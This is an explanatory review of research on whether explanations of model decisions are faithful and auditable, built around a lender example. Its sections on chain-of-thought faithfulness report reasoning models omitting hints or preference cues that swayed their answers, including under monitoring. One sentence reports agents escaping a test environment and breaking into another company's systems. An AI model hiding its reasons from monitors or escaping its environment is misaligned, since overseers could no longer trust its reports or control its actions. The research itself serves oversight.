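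Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of two success rates. Sensitivity is how often a user correctly recognizes a falling model, and specificity is how often she correctly recognizes a rising one, each measured on the model that is hardest for her. If she has only the attribution to go on, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If someone using the attribution recognizes every falling model at least 80% of the time, there is a rising model that she recognizes at most 20% of the time. She could do as well by ignoring the attribution and guessing "falling" 80% of the time.

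This result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about models trained in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also have some evidence on that. For a family of very simple curves, they prove that the attribution has the opposite sign to the curve's slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used the attributions to predict which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input, varying more than in 80% of comparable tests. To check these predictions, they took 20 cases per dataset, moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and ran the networks again. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better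 on some tables of data, but on images no method did much better than guessing.

People do draw the inferences the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

The theorem leaves several options open. Attributions work for linear models, and a gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change. A user can also run the model on many nearby inputs. To find out whether changing one input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that raises no false alarms and has

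$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

after *n* runs, where *L* is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of about 92%. Testing ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The lender would also need to know *L*, which is hard to establish for a large network.

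*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributing a separate value to each input fails even for simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that attributing a single value to the group can work. This supports treating the lender's joint penalty as one reason.

### Agreement between methods

If researchers have no known answer, they can at least check whether different methods agree. Scientists often trust a result more when several methods with different weaknesses produce it. Schuster and Boge apply this idea to explanations by requiring methods with the same goal to agree about the same case and to give different explanations for clearly different cases. Without the second requirement, methods could pass the test by agreeing regardless of what the model does.

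Several methods could still make the same mistake, so Schuster and Boge also require each method on its own to explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Many methods fail this requirement. In one experiment, researchers shifted all the input data by a constant, and several kinds of heatmap changed even though the network's predictions stayed the same. Rudin gives an example of the opposite failure, in which two very different predictions have nearly identical heatmaps.

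Failing these conditions is a good reason to distrust a method, but passing them is much weaker evidence of a match. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and they leave future experiments to find out how often the two occur together. The lender example shows how explanations can be consistent but wrong. LIME's wide fit and the Shapley values give the refused applicant identical numbers, and both wrongly suggest that clearing her delinquency would help most. Yet they also agree about her neighbour, and they explain the two women's scores differently, as they should. The methods agree because both split the joint penalty in half, so the second adds no independent evidence. El Kacemi and colleagues are similarly reassured that SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree, but they scored both methods with the same missing-word markers.

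Schuster and Boge write that consistency is generally the only way to make explanations more trustworthy, because researchers don't know the right answer. This seems too pessimistic when someone can run the model. Even if nobody knows the complete explanation of a black box, Bilodeau and colleagues found the right answers to narrow questions by changing an input and running the network again. If the lender wants to know whether removing the delinquency would change its decision, running the model once without it gives better evidence than agreement among any number of explanation methods.

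### Calls for formal definitions

Haufe and colleagues blame many of these problems on missing definitions. The inventors of LIME, for example, never specified which features it should highlight, so there is no independent standard for judging whether its output is wrong. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what users need to know and state it as a formal problem, then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with a known answer. Improvements such as greater stability would come last.

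Haufe and colleagues propose that any input a method marks as important must be statistically associated with what the model is meant to predict. They consider this requirement necessary for most common uses of explanations, including checks on whether a model relies on a protected trait. This goes too far, as the lender that adds a point to every woman's score shows. If women and men default equally often, sex is not statistically associated with default. A method that reported the effect of sex on the score would then break the requirement, while a method that hid the discrimination could satisfy it. The requirement suits explanations of who defaults, but an applicant who asks why the model refused her needs a different one. Haufe and colleagues do accept that different purposes need different definitions of correctness, and that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what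 its users wanted.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues make a similar case in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were supposed to achieve. They checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%, so the survey percentages are approximate.

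They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. More than three quarters still found the methods at least moderately helpful, though people who like such methods may have been more willing to answer.

Moshkovitz and colleagues note that randomizing weights, deleting inputs and retraining test different things, so an explanation method can pass one test and fail another. They ask researchers to state a precise goal, make claims that an experiment could refute, and choose a faithfulness test that fits the goal. They also want evidence that a good score on an automatic metric predicts how well people use the explanation in a real task. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc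 Methods*, hopes for a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that let researchers agree on what counted as progress. A single benchmark seems less suitable for explanations, since an applicant and an engineer can need different explanations of the same model output.

### Language models that explain their own answers

A lender could have a language model decide on applications and write the refusal letters, but a persuasive letter may not match how the model reached its decision. Siegel, Heess and colleagues distinguish two ways such text can be faithful in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024). Explanatory faithfulness means that the text reflects the factors behind the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the text, which is possible only if the model writes the text before the answer.

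Suppose the model writes "she has a delinquency" and then refuses the loan. To test explanatory faithfulness, the lender could delete the delinquency from her file and see whether the decision changes. To test causal faithfulness, it would leave the file alone and delete the sentence from the model's reasoning. A model that had settled on refusal before it wrote anything could pass the first test and fail the second. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites recent research finding that models often keep writing out their reasoning long after settling on an answer.

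An early test of faithfulness, from 2023, inserts a random word into a question. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention the word. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a model was asked whether a text about a carriage pulled by four horses implied that the horses were scrawny. Adding "joyous" changed its answer, and its new explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny.

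A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question in every explanation, just as a lender could by listing every entry in an applicant's file. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between how far an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. They applied this measure to Llama 2, a family of models from 2023. On a set of commonsense questions, the largest model's explanations left out only 24% of the words that had changed its answer, compared with 29% on a task that involved comparing sentences. But the correlation was 0.08 on the commonsense questions and 0.41 on the sentence task. The explanations of the commonsense answers tended to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

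More recent tests use a planted cue, such as a hint that a particular answer is correct. Researchers ask a question with and without the cue, pick out the cases where the cue changed the answer, and check whether the explanation mentions it. The explanation they check is usually the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

If the cue changed the answer, an explanation that omits it has left out a cause. The reasons it gives may still have played a part, and the omission does not show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. Some answers also change by chance, since a language model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Mentioning the cue does not prove that the explanation is faithful either, because the model may not have used it.

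Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged doing so less than 20% of the time. Other work from 2025 found that these models' reasoning tends to be more faithful when they need it to reach the answer.

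Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with cues about a user's preferences. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool. A model's reasoning counted as faithful only if it stated that the model would tailor its answer to the preference, not if it merely mentioned the preference.

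All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, and less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning had mixed effects and did not reliably close this gap.

These figures come from a language model that judged the reasoning. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but showed the same overall pattern. Gema and colleagues counted an answer as following the cue if it agreed with the user, which can also happen by coincidence. To reduce this problem, they left out cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue. Some coincidences probably remain, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose.

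*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Eleven models received cues that they had to decode, for example by solving an arithmetic problem. They tended to write out how they used the cue, even when they could have decoded it silently. Nobody had told them to conceal it, though, so the experiment does not show what they would write if instructed or trained to hide their reasons.

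The lender could run a similar test on its own language model by changing only the applicant's sex in a batch of files and running each version several times to allow for chance. If the model refused women more often than men with the same records, but the letters never mentioned sex, the letters would be omitting one of the causes of the refusals.

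## Whether an outsider can check the match

A lender can test its own letters by running its model on altered files. The applicant can't do this, and the lender may prefer that nobody does. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the law's purposes.

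### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where the parties want different things. A company that develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it is in a cooperative setting. A bank that has refused a loan is in an adversarial one, because it gains from an explanation that nobody can contest. Research on explanation methods mostly assumes cooperation, while the legal debate is mostly about adversarial cases.

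1. When the law gives someone a claim to an explanation, the party that has to provide it usually has opposed interests.
2. The law wants explanations so that people can trust a system, contest its decisions or do better next time. Only true explanations serve these purposes.
3. A complex model's output has no single true reason. Each explanation method describes some property of the model, and nothing in the model makes one property the right one to describe.
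4. The provider can therefore pick, from many defensible explanations, one that suits it.
5. An outsider cannot show that the provider picked wrongly, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.
6. So post-hoc explanations do not serve the law's purposes in adversarial settings.

We come to trust a human expert who explains herself well over many years, partly because she would lose that trust if she gave a false explanation. But a lender may send an applicant only one letter, so it risks little by misleading the applicant.

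The weak point is the move from step 3 to step 5, because a model can have many true explanations and still have false ones. There are fifteen ways to remove one or more of the refused applicant's four faults, and thirteen of them would have got her the loan. The lender can truthfully tell her that she would have got it without the delinquency and the inquiries, and leave out her short history and high utilization. But if it said that clearing the delinquency alone would have been enough, a single run of the model would show that the claim was false. The argument therefore shows that the provider can choose among true explanations, but not that it can give any reason it likes.

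Selection is already a serious problem, because the lender can send the neighbour a true letter that leaves out the unlawful point for being a woman. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to leave less room for such selection, though they know of no research that tests them in adversarial settings. If the lender published its formula, the applicant could at least work out all thirteen counterfactuals herself.

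### How much choice the provider has

Bordt and colleagues list four things the provider can vary: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data. Their experiments show the effects of some of these choices.

They trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained one person's prediction with four methods. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age. DiCE, used here to score the importance of each input, ranked capital gains as the most important. On the German Credit data, which have 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each individual.

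Changing the model had a similar effect. For a typical person in the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a gradient-boosted tree also worked for a logistic regression, although the two models were about equally accurate (76% and 74%). On diabetes records, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction 94% of the time, but the SHAP explanations for the same prediction could differ between the two models. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of a model trained on random labels.

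Some of these results compare charts for individual people, so they illustrate the differences rather than measure them. The additional charts cover the first people in each test set, so Bordt and colleagues did not pick them for effect. A later study, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), counted such differences across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs of models with matching predictions, at least one of the three most important inputs differed, and in 8.0% all three differed. In one comparison, sex could be among the top three inputs for a logistic regression but not for a boosted tree that made the same prediction.

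Two models that compute different things should have different explanations, so both explanations can be faithful. If the two models predict default equally well, the lender can deploy the one whose explanations look more harmless. Several researchers have shown that a provider can also falsify explanations.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares six explanation methods on four datasets to measure how often they disagree about the same model. For a neural network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of an image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation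 of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. In a separate online study, they showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the participants' reasons concerned a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better fitted their intuition. Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The numbers are small, but many participants chose by plausibility or habit even though they had no applicant to mislead. A lender that did the same could easily end up with the explanations it found most comfortable, without intending to deceive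 anyone.

One could object that most of these disagreements are only apparent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that methods often compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. It proposes checking that two methods explain the same output, treat missing inputs alike and use the same baseline before reporting a real conflict. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to how methods mask inputs and handle interactions. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that these differences are their point. Both sides seem right, because an engineer can choose the quantity she needs, but an applicant has to accept the one the lender chose.

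### The examiner's dilemma

A regulator or a court could appoint an examiner to check the lender's explanations. Bordt and colleagues think this creates a dilemma. If the examiner cannot run the model on files she chooses, she cannot tell whether the explanations have anything to do with the decisions. If she can, she no longer needs the explanations, because she can test the model for discrimination directly, using tests she designed herself.

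Access to the source code and training data would not solve the problem with the explanations either. The examiner could confirm that the lender had run LIME properly, but she would have no standard for deciding whether LIME, with those settings, was the right choice. Bordt and colleagues leave open how much an examiner can establish by querying a model, and claim only that she can establish it without the lender's explanations.

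### What collected letters can reveal

Two years later, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out what an examiner can learn without free access to the model. In their setup, the examiner, which might be a consumer group, collects the files, decisions and explanations of *n* people drawn at random but cannot invent files of its own.

They treat an explanation of person *x* as a region $R_x$ of similar cases together with a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to imitate the model *f* inside that region. The error of the explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

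$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\big]$$

The auditor wants to estimate how many people received an explanation whose error exceeds some threshold. The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing procedure there are a model and a set of explanations that it will misjudge at least a third of the time if

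$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where ε is the larger of two tolerances for error in the estimate, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small ε, the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of people that grows at about the same rate. The reason is simple: an auditor can test a claim about a region only on people who fall inside it.

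Suppose the lender writes, "We refuse everyone with a short history, high utilization and a delinquency." If all sixteen combinations of faults are equally common, this rule covers one applicant in eight. A group with 1,000 files could check the rule against about 125 of them, and a single approval among those would refute it.

More inputs can make the regions far smaller. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population with *d* inputs in which a linear explanation of certain cases either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With four inputs, that limit is one person in 27, so 1,000 files would contain about 37 useful ones. With 20 inputs, as in the German Credit data, it is one in 1.16 billion, which is more people than any lender has as customers. The population is artificial, so real credit records may be easier to audit. The theory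 does not cover SHAP, whose values do not come with a region.

These bounds apply to an auditor who cannot choose which files to examine. An auditor who could choose would need far fewer. By a standard statistical bound, about 740 files drawn from one applicant's region are enough to estimate the error of that applicant's explanation to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however small the region is. The auditor would need to know what realistic applicants in that region look like, but would not have to wait for a billion applicants. Bordt and colleagues therefore seem right that letters alone are often impossible to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg draw the same conclusion and call for auditors with more access to the model.

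### Why the applicant still needs an explanation

Explanations may still save work for an auditor who has that access. *XAudit* (2022) found that auditors who received explanations along with a model's answers needed significantly fewer queries on average, although the worst case varied greatly with the method. It left audits with incorrect explanations, the case that matters here, for later research.

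More importantly, the auditor and the applicant want to know different things. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three purposes of explanations: justifying the use of a model, showing a person how to get a better result in future, and letting her contest a result she has already had. An auditor's direct tests serve the first purpose well, since they may establish that the lender's model treats women and men alike. But only the applicant knows what her balances were, and she won't look for an error in her utilization figure unless someone tells her that utilization mattered.

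The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on this kind of need. As Oh reports, she argues that people need explanations for "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to institutions that make decisions about them. She accepts simplified explanations but sets stricter requirements when a decision can harm someone.

The two roles are compatible if the lender writes the letters and an auditor checks a sample of them against the model. If 1% of the letters contained false claims, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The applicant would still have to trust that the auditor is independent and competent, and that her own letter is not among the false ones the audit missed.

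The auditor, in turn, has to trust that the lender's answers come from the model that makes the decisions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a protocol that keeps a provider from tailoring its replies to the audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested what helps an auditor detect misreported replies. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and had another network judge whether a reported reply was the classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the classifiers' internal layers was decisive for this task. More queries and more computing power mattered more than internal access for estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups.

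These models were small, and the auditing networks learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor would rarely have. Still, the results qualify the claim that an examiner with query access can test the model herself. Query access may be enough to measure discrimination by an honest provider, but catching a dishonest one may take access to the model's internals. Auditors often get less access than that. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

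### Fixing the method in advance

Even if an auditor finds that every sampled letter is true, the lender could have selectively left sex out of all of them. One remedy is to take that choice away from the lender by fixing the method, its settings and the reference point before any applications arrive.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, show why the timing matters. They call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the provider's own selection rule. In their example, a lender says it prefers explanations that change as little as possible about the applicant. It tells a woman she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, although changing her gender alone would have been enough.

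An auditor with the lender's full code can sometimes catch this. In one experiment on census records, the provider claimed to minimize the number of changes but secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. Checking the first ten people revealed nothing, but eight of the first 100 had received an explanation with more changes than necessary. However, a provider that may announce its rule after seeing the candidate explanations can pick a respectable rule that favours the one it wants.

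Scoring the explanations' quality is an even weaker check. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each with and without the ban on sensitive inputs. In 25 pairs, the run with the ban needed fewer changes on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better. The method searches at random and stops at the first counterfactual it finds, so luck can outweigh the effect of the ban. A provider can also run the search with many random seeds (the numbers that start a random process) and report only the run it likes. An outsider who repeats that run can confirm that it is genuine but won't discover the others.

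Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators to set standards in each field, such as banking, for the method, the ranking rule and the choice of seeds. US credit law is much less specific because, as Shanklin and colleagues note, it requires no single method.

A fixed rule prevents the lender from choosing case by case, but whoever writes the rule can still get it wrong. If the regulator required two reasons based on a comparison with all applicants, the neighbour's letter would omit her sex and still comply. A rule that required the lender to report every change that would have reversed the decision by itself would expose the extra point in the neighbour's case. But the refused applicant's letter would be empty, because she scores 4.5 with the extra point and no single change lowers that by more than 4.

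The rule also leaves the lender free to choose its model with the resulting letters in mind.

### Proving that the lender followed the procedure

Even with an agreed method, the applicant has to trust that the lender applied it to the model that refused her. Publishing the model would let her check, but lenders treat their models as trade secrets. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof offers a way to check without publication. It convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, as *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains.

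Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built such a system for LIME. It works in four steps.

1. Before it receives any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. If the lender later changes the weights, they no longer match the string. It can commit to LIME's settings in the same way.
2. When the applicant submits her file, her software sends a random number. The system combines it with a random number that the lender has already committed to, and uses the result to generate the altered copies of her file that LIME needs.
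3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly with the committed model and settings.
4. Her software checks the proof.

In the second step, neither side controls the combined number used as the seed, so the lender cannot keep rerunning LIME with different seeds until it gets a convenient answer. To save time, the proof shows only that the lender's weighted sum is close to the best possible, which is easier than repeating LIME's search for the best one.

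Yadav and colleagues tried the system on three datasets, including German Credit. For neural networks with standard LIME, the lender took at most about a minute and a half to produce a proof, and the applicant's side took about 0.12 seconds to check it. The proofs were no larger than 13 kilobytes. These times are practical for a loan application, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the experiments do not show how long a proof for a much larger model would take.

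The proof shows that the lender followed the agreed procedure, but not that the explanation matches what it is meant to explain. If the agreed settings produce the wide fit, the lender can prove beyond reasonable doubt that it ran LIME correctly, and the applicant will still receive numbers that wrongly predict the effect of removing any one of her faults. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that explanations also have to be faithful and robust, and that their system cannot stop a lender from training a model that makes biased decisions but produces harmless explanations. Cryptographic guarantees also rest on assumptions that may fail in practice.

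*Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact SHAP values for neural networks, or guaranteed bounds on them, where earlier methods usually gave estimates. An auditor with the model's weights could use it to reject a letter with miscalculated values, but not to determine whether the lender used a suitable reference point.

When an explanation is a claim about particular outputs, a proof can show that it matches the model, not just that the lender followed the procedure. A counterfactual depends on only two outputs, one for the applicant's actual data and one for the changed data. *ExpProof* already proves the model's outputs for the altered copies that LIME uses, so similar tools could prove these two directly. The applicant would then know that the claim matched the committed model without seeing the formula or relying on an auditor. She would still have to trust that the lender had not chosen the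 counterfactual least likely to cause it trouble from the thirteen it could prove.
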